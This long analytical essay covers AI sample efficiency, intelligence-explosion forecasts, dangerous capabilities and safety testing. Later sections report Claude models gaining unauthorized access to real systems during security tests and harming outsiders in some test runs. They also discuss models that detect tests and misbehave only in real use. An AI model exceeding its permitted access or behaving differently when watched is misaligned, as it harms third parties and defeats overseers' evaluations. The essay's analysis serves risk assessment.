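The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared the data needs of people and machines in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026). Somebody who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while developers train frontier models on tens to hundreds of trillions. Patel calls this close to a millionfold difference, but that is the high end of the range. A model trained on ten trillion tokens gets 50,000 times as many as a person.

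Patel rejects the objection that evolution did most of a person's learning before birth, because the genome is too small to hold that much knowledge. It holds about 3 gigabytes by Patel's count (nearer 0.75 at two bits per letter), whereas the parameters of a frontier model fill terabytes. Evolution may have supplied good settings and goals for learning, but the brain has to acquire most of its knowledge within a lifetime. Patel adds that a head start from evolution can't explain why even pretrained models need so much data to learn a new skill. Developers hire hundreds of experts to teach such a model one skill, whereas an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language.

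The second reply is stronger, though it applies to training and not to what a model learns within a conversation. A model can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its manual once, but it then forgets what it learned, as Kelly complained.

Another objection is that the comparison leaves out what people see, hear and touch. Patel estimates that including this data would bring the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens and shrink the gap to between a hundredfold and ten-thousandfold. Patel replies that blind and deaf people miss much of this data and are just as intelligent. This is good evidence that no single sense is essential, but weaker evidence that sensory experience as a whole counts for little, since a blind child still learns a great deal about objects by handling them.

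### What would unlimited parameters save?

Larger models need less data to reach the same performance, but Patel calculates that even infinitely many parameters would reduce the data needed only about tenfold. Patel puts frontier models at roughly 5 trillion parameters, and the brain has about 100 trillion synapses, so growing models to the brain's size would also reduce the data needed by no more than about tenfold.

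The calculation uses a formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022 and that researchers call the Chinchilla scaling law, after the model they trained with it:

**L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β**

L is the model's error in predicting text, N is its number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that no model could remove, and A and B are constants. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28.

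Training takes computation roughly proportional to N × D. For a given amount of computation, the error is lowest when

**α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β**

At that point the parameter term, A / N^α, is β / α = 0.82 times as large as the data term, B / D^β. With infinitely many parameters, the parameter term disappears, so the data term can grow to 1.82 times its old size without raising the total error. The data needed then falls by a factor of

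**(1 + β / α)^(1/β) = 1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5**

A, B and E cancel out, so only the exponents matter. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found errors in the original fit and re-estimated α at about 0.35 and β at about 0.37, which gives a factor of 7.1. Patel's claim that other constants would not change the result therefore seems right. With equal exponents, the saving would reach a thousandfold only if both were as low as 0.1.

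But the calculation assumes the best balance of parameters and data, which developers deliberately depart from. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) notes that developers train frontier models on up to 100 times more data than the formula recommends, because smaller models cost less to run. In such a model, the shortage of parameters causes most of the avoidable error, so adding parameters saves much more data than it would in a balanced model. The table gives the reduction in data at equal error, with the 2022 exponents first and the 2024 exponents second.

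| Original model | 20 times the parameters | Unlimited parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Best balance of size and data | 4.5 or 4.1 | 8.5 or 7.1 |
| 100 times the recommended data | 45 or 68 | 140 or 180 |

For today's models, then, "about ten" may be too low by a factor of more than ten. A 140-fold reduction would still leave a millionfold gap at about 7,000-fold. If sensory data counts as human data, the gap is smaller, and the same reduction could close much of it. The argument therefore depends at least as much on what counts as human data as on the algebra.

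None of these figures is very reliable at the extremes. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to models with up to about 16 billion parameters, and the brain has thousands of times as many synapses. In Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), James Tillman doubts another estimate based on Chinchilla scaling because it implies that an ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and would learn for a million years.

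### A learning algorithm from inside a data centre

Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's September 2026 essay on data bottlenecks, accepts that current AI learns inefficiently but expects this to change. In his scenario, AI systems first become as good as people at AI research. They then improve AI software inside a data centre until they find a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does. Finally, companies use that algorithm to train AI to do jobs in the wider economy.

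Davidson argues that a learning algorithm developed on digital tasks may also work on physical ones, even if the networks it trained on digital tasks do not. The AlphaZero algorithm can master either chess or Go, although a network it trains on chess plays Go badly. Researchers developed the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved on the savannah, yet people can use it to learn string theory.

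Davidson also thinks AI companies are better placed than evolution was, because they can measure how well a method transfers to new tasks and try again. They might develop a method on coding and mathematics, test whether it can learn *World of Warcraft*, specialised accounting software and obscure government computer systems, then try it on a few physical tasks. An algorithm that can learn all of these could probably learn warehouse work too.

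Davidson estimates that real-world data would then take months to gather. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience of that job. Some firms would refuse to share their data, but he expects exclusive deals and competition to overcome most resistance. He guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the software intelligence explosion.

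That estimate accounts for the volume of experience but not for how long outcomes take to appear. Four months of recordings from 1,000 cancer doctors would contain 300 years of practice, but no patient would have been followed for longer than four months. Old medical records could supply some of the missing long-term outcomes for existing treatments, but not for new ones.

### A tax on new ideas

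Davidson makes two main concessions about the explosion itself. He calls the first a *paradigm tax*. Today's models understand the transformer because people have written millions of tutorials, discussions and programs about it. When AI invents a successor, the only writing about it will be a few AI-written papers, which won't be enough for a learner that needs many examples. AI could fall back below human level on its own inventions until it has generated enough teaching material or learned to manage with less.

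The second problem is data quality. Developers now improve their data by filtering out bad text and paying experts for good demonstrations. Once AI surpasses the best experts, it will have to produce better examples than any that exist, which takes more work than collecting existing ones. Davidson would be surprised if the two problems together made the explosion take more than twice as long. He is less confident about the stage before the explosion, when a lack of data on research skills might significantly delay the automation of AI research.

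He argues that neither problem would stop progress from accelerating, because each slows every step by about the same proportion. If successive generations of AI took 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months to develop, making each take 50% longer would change those times to 18, 9, 4.5 and 2.25 months, and each generation would still take half as long as the one before.

The real-world feedback bottleneck is different because it adds a fixed wait to each generation. If every generation also needed two months of testing on patients or in factories, the times would be 14, 8, 5 and 3.5 months, and no later generation could take less than two. Davidson's scenario avoids this wait during the explosion because AI research happens mostly inside computers, but the wait would still apply afterwards in any field where each improvement depends on a slow result.

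Computing power could also limit the explosion. Some methods work well only in very large training runs, and a company can't do more of these runs without more hardware. Davidson (2026) concludes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that this counts against an explosion, but guesses that the effect is small, given how companies probably measure their progress.

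### Nothing to select from

Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, made the opposing case before Davidson's essay appeared. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that sample efficiency is useless where there are no samples. The internet contains plenty of advice about negotiating or running a company but almost no step-by-step records of anyone doing either. Reed compares training a model on such text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. Programming is the exception because the text of a program is the work itself.

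Selection has the same limitation, because it can't find a good example in a collection that has none. Active learning could identify a new example that would help, but somebody would still have to produce it.

Reed also doubts that isolated AI researchers could recognise a good learning algorithm, because they would have to judge it by imperfect tests. Maintainers of software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a popular programming test. Without varied real-world problems, AI could keep improving its scores while learning little that works in practice. Some information doesn't exist until people act, such as how customers will respond to a product that nobody has sold yet.

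Davidson's plan includes some real tasks, which answers part of this objection. But Reed told Transformer that even a determined effort would take time. If every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, narrated their work and answered an AI's questions, he suspects that developers would first need months of data and that their first attempt would fail. They would then have to learn how to use this new kind of data and try again. He expects such delays to add several years to the process.

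In the formula for elapsed time, Davidson mostly addresses N / ρ, since a thousand people can record at once. Reed worries about r, the number of rounds. Neither has much evidence for how many rounds are needed, and Reed calls part of his case a guess. The first round seems likely to fail, since the early results of GPT-5's protein experiment were also unreliable, but later rounds could go faster once developers know how to use the recordings.

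Others share Reed's doubt about simulation. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* presents the two reinforcement-learning researchers' "big world hypothesis", that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so a learner has to keep correcting its picture of the world. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra gave a lasting gap between simulation and reality as a reason there might be no explosion by 2036, according to 张 in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*.

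### Patel's shorter forecast

In June, Patel left open whether AI that learns inefficiently could do the research needed to make it learn efficiently. By November, Patel thought it probably could (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. Patel now forecasts AI that matches the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

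Mathematics was a major reason, because AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, including a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) thinks AI research is even better suited to this kind of work, because companies care whether a method improves a model and don't need a theory of why. Patel's examples of measurable goals include lower error on unseen text and faster learning of an unfamiliar video game.

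There are signs of faster progress on the first of these. OpenAI published the prediction error of 13 of its models on text from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that since February 2026 this error has fallen about seven times as fast as it did from 2022 to 2025. But the falling error doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better data, larger models or more computation. Code is also a field with fast feedback, so the trend may not hold where feedback is slow.

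Patel's new forecast is consistent with the earlier comparison with people. Patel assumes that a poor learner can still do excellent research when it can try millions of ideas and check them easily. Nathan Lambert, who trains open language models, expects a smaller effect. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) predicts that AI will make experiments much easier without making the models dramatically different in nature.

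### How much of the progress comes from choosing data?

Better selection has already sped up AI progress by saving computation. Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. The newer data cut the computation needed to reach a given test score 12-fold, and the newer designs cut it 3.7-fold. Much of the data's improvement came from better filtering, including software that predicts which pages will help a model learn, though the newer datasets also drew on far more of the web.

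Patel and Han expect filtering to matter less for large models, which fits what Mohri and colleagues found: larger models eventually did better on unfiltered text. The experiments used at most 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, tens of millions of times fewer than the largest training runs. All the selected text already existed, so the 12-fold gain doesn't measure how quickly a laboratory could collect new results.

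Choosing data is one way to learn from fewer real examples. Davidson lists better training algorithms, learning within a conversation, synthetic data and entirely new approaches. He is unsure that models trained from scratch will ever learn from as few examples as people do, and is more hopeful about models that build new concepts while they work. Selection could be combined with these methods. For example, a robot might choose which cup to grasp next, practise the grasp in a learned simulation and remember the result.

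Selection may also contribute less once an explosion begins. Filtering can raise the average quality of human text only as far as that of the best human text. To go further, AI would have to generate better examples and find a way to identify them. A proof checker can check examples in mathematics, but checking them in medicine may require another trial.

Forecasters should also avoid counting the gains from selection twice. Many forecasts of an intelligence explosion extrapolate past growth in software efficiency, which already includes the gains from better data. A new selection method would justify an earlier date only if it made efficiency grow faster than before.

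### From digital tasks to physical ones

A rule for choosing data is part of a learning algorithm, so Davidson's argument about transfer should apply to it. But his examples are weaker evidence for transfer to fields where feedback is slow. AlphaZero can master both chess and Go, but both games provide results instantly and for free. The transformer moved from text to images after people had collected the images. Human learning evolved in the physical world and then extended to abstract tasks, which is the opposite of the transfer needed here.

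Selection rules transfer in a weak sense. Engineers can use uncertainty sampling on photographs, sentences or chemicals. Robots trained with HIL-SERL learn from stored experience much as programs that play Atari games do. Attia and colleagues developed their battery search partly in simulation, and it found good charging methods for real batteries.

Selection rules have a poor record of staying better than random choice across different tasks, even digital ones. Several pruning scores and active learning methods did well on some image collections but much less well on others. A company that found the best rule for coding problems would have little reason to assume that it would also be the best in a chemistry laboratory.

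A direct test of transfer would rank ten selection rules on digital tasks, rank them again on physical tasks with the same number of measured outcomes, and compare the rankings. It would need many physical repetitions to separate good rules from lucky ones. Davidson argues for transfer using examples rather than a test like this.

### Six months of collecting and four of waiting

Even a rule that transferred perfectly would leave the waiting time. Consider a ten-month project that spends six months collecting experience and four waiting for results. If selection reduces the number of interactions by a factor of s and changes nothing else, the project takes

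**T = 6 / s + 4 months**

| Reduction in interactions | Collecting (months) | Waiting (months) | Total (months) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 2-fold | 3 | 4 | 7 | 1.4 |
| 6-fold | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2.0 |
| 10-fold | 0.6 | 4 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |

The sixfold reduction matches the median that Adesiji and colleagues found in benchmarks of self-driving laboratories. A perfect learner would save only one more month. If the four months were two rounds of two months each, and choosing well required four rounds, a tenfold reduction would give 0.6 + 8 = 8.6 months, and most of the benefit would disappear.

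In a ten-month search for a proof, by contrast, if almost all the time goes on generating attempts and the checks take a few hours in total, a tenfold reduction in attempts cuts the project to about one month. Software is similar when automatic tests can show whether a program works, but not when developers need to know whether customers will still like it in a year. AI research falls somewhere in between, since small experiments take hours and the largest training runs take months.

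So better selection could widen the gap between fields. For example, AI might become ten times faster at problems with quick checks, while medicine or materials testing became twice as fast. Faster AI research could still help the slow fields by finding better early signs or designing faster equipment, which would shorten the four months directly.

### Observations that would favour each side

The number of hours a robot needs to learn a new task would be more informative than whether it succeeds. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the AI researcher Ege Erdil predicts that by 2027 AI will beat any game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. But he gives only about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert, while Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario,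 puts it above 50%. A robot that folds laundry would strongly support Davidson's view if it learned from an afternoon's practice, with a method developed only on digital tasks, but would fit Reed's view just as well if it needed a million recorded demonstrations.

Spending on expert data is another indicator. AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on it, according to Transformer. Total spending could keep rising under either view, because companies want to teach more skills. Davidson's view implies that the number of experts needed per skill should fall sharply as learning improves, while Reed's implies that each new field will still need its own large collection of expert data.

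The gap between test scores and real use would also help show whether Reed is right. If scores kept rising while maintainers, customers and patients noticed little difference, that would support his view. It would suggest he is wrong if software maintainers began accepting nearly everything that automatic graders pass, and if the same improvement appeared in fields the developers had not trained for.

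The most direct evidence would come from a company that tried something like the TSMC experiment. If its AI could run part of a factory after one four-month round of recording, collecting data would seem to delay progress only briefly. If the third or fourth round still revealed basic mistakes, the speed of progress would depend more on the number of rounds needed than on the number of cameras.

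## Which dangerous capabilities could arrive sooner?

Cyberattack and AI research are the dangerous capabilities most likely to arrive early, because computers can check most attempts without waiting for real-world results. Better selection of which experience to learn from probably makes more difference to persuasion and robotics, where results also come quickly but each trial requires a real person or machine.

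The formula for elapsed time, T ≈ r × L + N / ρ, explains why. Selection reduces N, the number of trials, so it saves the most time where results arrive quickly but trials are hard to run in large numbers. It saves little time in the search for software flaws, because a program can make so many attempts per hour on a copy of the software that N / ρ is already small. In biology, much of the time is spent waiting for living things to grow (r × L), which selection does not shorten. The table gives rough judgments for five capabilities.

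| Capability | Time to a result | Cost per trial | Simulation | Main limit | Does selection loosen it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Seconds to hours | Low | Good for software, poor for a whole organisation | Permission, on real targets | Partly |
| AI research | Minutes to months | Low to very high | Small experiments predict large ones imperfectly | Volume | Yes, by saving computation |
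| Persuasion | Minutes, or months for lasting effects | A few dollars | Moderate | Volume, then latency | Yes for immediate effects |
| Biological weapons | Days to months | High | Poor | Latency and permission | Slightly |
| Physical robotics | Seconds to minutes | Moderate | Good for movement, poor for unusual events | Volume and rarity | Volume yes, rarity little |

### Sixty hours to find, a month to check

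HAWK is a method for producing digital signatures, which prove that a message or file is authentic. It was designed to withstand quantum computers and was a candidate for a US government standard. It had survived two years of expert review when Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a much faster attack in about 60 hours, for about $100,000. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work needed to break the smallest version fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) also reports the weakness. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the attack put no real messages at risk.

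Several copies of the model worked on the problem, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible before another made it work. The 60 hours included checking the answer, which was easy because the attack runs from start to finish on a computer.

A second result took much longer to check. Mythos Preview spent a week finding a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. The attack needs far too much data to run, so two researchers had to study the argument instead, and they took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Feedback can therefore be slow even in a digital field when people can only check an answer by understanding it.

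Neither result shows how much selection contributed, because Anthropic did not compare different ways of choosing what to try. Both results concern mathematics, and attacks on working organisations are harder to practise. An attacker can copy common software and experiment on the copy, but cannot copy the staff and monitoring of the organisation that uses it. Each failed attempt on the real network gives the defenders a chance to notice the attacker and shut them out. Selection may help an attacker mainly by reducing the number of these failed attempts.

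AI research is limited mainly by how many experiments the available hardware can run, and researchers have no defender to avoid. Selection methods that save computation therefore directly increase the number of experiments they can run. Forecasts that AI research will accelerate rely partly on such savings.

### Learning from people's responses

The largest experiments on persuasion by AI show how quickly a system can learn what persuades people. In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported three experiments in which almost 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after the conversation, so each trial gave a result within minutes.

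The researchers used results from earlier conversations to train a second model to predict how persuasive a reply would be. The chatbot then drafted several replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. Training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, while changing the instructions in the prompt increased persuasiveness by up to 27%. A small open model trained this way became about as persuasive as the far larger GPT-4o. The methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models less accurate.

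Selection reduces the need for real experience here, because the software can discard a weak reply without trying it on anyone. But the predictor first needed training conversations with people, and their answers showed only what they thought immediately afterwards. In follow-up surveys, roughly 40% of the effect remained after a month. A developer optimising for lasting persuasion would need to wait a month in every round, and one trying to learn what changes elections would need to wait years.

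Needing permission does little to limit experiments in persuasion. In 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich disclosed that they had posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments in a debating forum on Reddit without telling its members. Their preliminary results suggested that the comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human ones. After protests, the researchers decided not to publish the study, but they had already run the experiment, and an attacker would not need to publish.

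In robotics, as in persuasion, each trial is quick but uses real-world resources. HIL-SERL showed that reusing experience can cut training time for some narrow tasks to an hour or two, and practice in simulation can cut it further. Unusual situations remain difficult because a robot has to encounter them or somebody has to think to simulate them. Much of the danger would come from combining robots with other capabilities, since an AI that can handle objects depends less on human help.

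### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

For biological weapons, the best public evidence comes from a randomized trial of people with almost no laboratory experience. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 77 participants had access to the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, with safety filters off. Another 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, without instructions or human help, both groups attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus.

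Only four people with language models completed all three core tasks, compared with five without them. The group with models did better at one of the three, keeping cells alive in culture. In that task, 69% succeeded with models and 55% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models also succeeded about six days earlier and in fewer attempts. In exit surveys, both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. This fits the argument from tacit knowledge, because a video can show what healthy cells look like better than a written answer can.

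The trial cannot rule out a moderate benefit, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6. Effects above that range are therefore unlikely for novices using those models. Experts might have gained more, since they can recognise a wrong answer.

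The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which are limited mainly by permission. A system that chose every experiment perfectly would still have to wait for cells to grow and would not gain access to controlled materials.

Testing also takes time. Companies released two new models during the eight-week trial, and the results appeared six months after it ended, so they describe models that most users had already stopped using. The available assessments of later models are less direct. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) discusses Anthropic's judgment that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance. Anthropic already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached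 a lower threshold, which covers known weapons.

### Fewer failures to notice

If a dangerous capability takes fewer trials to develop, outsiders may see fewer failures before it works. Suppose it takes 1,000 failed attempts, and outsiders have a 1% chance of noticing each one. They can expect about ten warnings, and the chance that they see none is less than 1 in 20,000. If better selection cuts the number of failed attempts to 100, they can expect one warning, with a 37% chance of none. With only ten failed attempts, the chance of no warning is about 90%.

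A government can get fewer warnings and still have as much time to act. If each of the active learner's 12 tests in the salt problem took a month, the tests would take a year but produce only 12 results for anyone to notice. A government that waited for visible failures before acting could waste most of that year.

The number of warnings found also depends on who is looking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. A configuration error had connected the tests to the internet, although the models' instructions described a simulation. Anthropic found three of the cases in an initial search of about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, from January 2026, only in August because the initial search had missed a set of transcripts from tests with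 internet access.

Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A quick filter flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four cases and no others of similar severity. Starting with a smaller pool was a reasonable way to save effort, but a selection method can't find cases outside its pool.

### Thresholds that efficiency can undercut

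Some laws use training computation to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, while California's SB 53 sets its threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶. Better selection lets a developer match an older model while staying below these thresholds. Patel and Han measured a 12-fold saving with newer datasets, but they doubt it would hold for large models. If it did, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations would take about 8 × 10²⁴, below both thresholds.

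Computation thresholds mainly miss models from companies that follow the leaders. The leading developers usually spend their savings from more efficient training on a better model instead of a cheaper one, so their largest training runs would still exceed the threshold. A threshold can also miss gains from real-world experience. A chatbot trained on the responses of a million people may be much more persuasive than one trained on invented conversations, even if both took the same amount of computation.

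Regulators could instead set thresholds for what a model can do, but capability tests also lag behind. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed the models that existed on July 15, but it came nearly four months later, in November. METR agreed that these models posed a low risk of catastrophe but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

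Capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also becoming harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning they no longer separate stronger models from weaker ones.

### Does the danger begin at deployment?

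Narayanan and Kapoor respond to worries about sudden capabilities in general by arguing that risk arises mainly when people deploy AI, so society can still defend itself after a capability exists. For instance, an email provider can block fraudulent messages whichever model wrote them. A persuasive chatbot still needs an audience, and a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and skilled people.

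The reply is strongest for biology, where these later steps are slow and governments can control some of them. It is weakest for cyberattacks, because copying a program takes seconds and an attacker can skip slow organisational adoption, as Kapoor and Narayanan accept. Safeguards at deployment can also fail without anyone noticing. According to the same blog post on the risk report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers meant to catch requests for help with known chemical and biological weapons.

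Testing can also affect people before any deployment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines an exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations. If such a test counts as a deployment because the model was acting in the world, then deployment starts before the developer knows whether the model is safe, and society has less time to prepare than the reply suggests.

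AISI no longer enables internet access by default in this kind of test, which protects outsiders but makes the tests less realistic. The permission limit applies to safety research as well as dangerous capabilities.

### Finding rare failures with fewer tests

Safety testers face the same shortage of informative experience as other learners. Even if the nine bad runs had gone well, all 43 runs together would have ruled out only failure rates above about 7%, at 95% confidence. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) give a larger-scale example in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. If one prompt in a hundred million leads a model to help with something it should refuse, a test with a million prompts will probably miss the failure, but ten billion real prompts will include about a hundred such cases.

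Adaptive testing looks for failures by building each new test on the earlier tests that came closest to causing one. It can find a failure much sooner than random testing, but *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that finding a failure does not show how often it occurs. Suppose 5% of a tester's chosen prompts cause a failure, and prompts like these make up one in 100,000 of real users' prompts. They would then cause one failure per two million user prompts. This correction requires knowing how common such prompts are, just as using importance sampling to correct for staged dangers in traffic requires knowing how common those dangers are.

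The possible reduction in samples is large because the computer can produce every trial itself. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* reports that an earlier method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples for harmful outputs that occur about once in 10,000. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) compared several methods on toxic stories, giving each method 14,336 samples. For one rare event, the direct estimate from 1,048,576 samples was 1.24 in 100,000, based on just 13 cases. A tester with 14,336 random samples would most likely have seen none.

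A tester can also forecast failures too rare to appear in the test at all. A model that refuses a harmful request once may comply if somebody repeats it often enough, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found this even without prompts designed to trick the model. The chance p of a harmful answer therefore tells a tester more than a single pass or fail. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, convert p into a score:

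**score = −log(−log p)**

For the riskiest queries, this score tends to rise by the same amount each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Jones and colleagues draw a straight line through the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries expected in real use. In this invented example, the tester extrapolates from 1,000 queries to 100,000.

| How rare the query is | Its chance of producing a harmful answer | Source |
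|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

Even the worst query in the test produces a harmful answer only once in 10,000 attempts, so the test results don't look alarming. Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

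The method assumes the test contains the same kinds of query as real use. When Schwarzer and Niekum applied it to toxic prompts from real users, it underestimated the highest risk of an offensive reply for all eleven models they tried. If a dangerous kind of query is too rare to appear in the test, the line describes only the other kinds, and extending it won't account for the missing kind.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its rare failures are easier to predict from its common behaviour. In a game where a model must never reveal a password, this reduced the squared error of the forecasts about 60-fold. The training used a large set of inputs, so the developer has to collect enough of them to include the rare kinds. Later testers can then use fewer inputs.

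### Models that recognise a test

Forecasts and corrections both assume that a model behaves in the test as it would in real use. Suppose a model recognises 95% of tests and misbehaves only when it believes the situation is real. A true failure rate of 1% would then appear as 0.05%, and more tests would narrow the uncertainty around that figure without correcting it. Adaptive testing might make this worse, because the situations most likely to provoke a failure can also look the most contrived.

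Recent models can detect that they are being tested, but developers do not always report how much this changes the models' behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses audits in which investigators examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2. The investigators linked awareness of being tested to one of the model's choices in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. Anthropic gave little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

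The same uncertainty affects the follow-up to the AISI incident. Newer Claude models behaved better when investigators repeated the scenario, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The improvement would be good news if it came from better training, but not if the models had become better at spotting tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that capabilities change suddenly as models grow.

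In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed for METR how much this evidence can rule out. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low as of July. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

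They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. This reason weakens as models become more capable, and better selection of experience could make that happen faster. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) considers it hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk of losing control of AI even a few months ahead.
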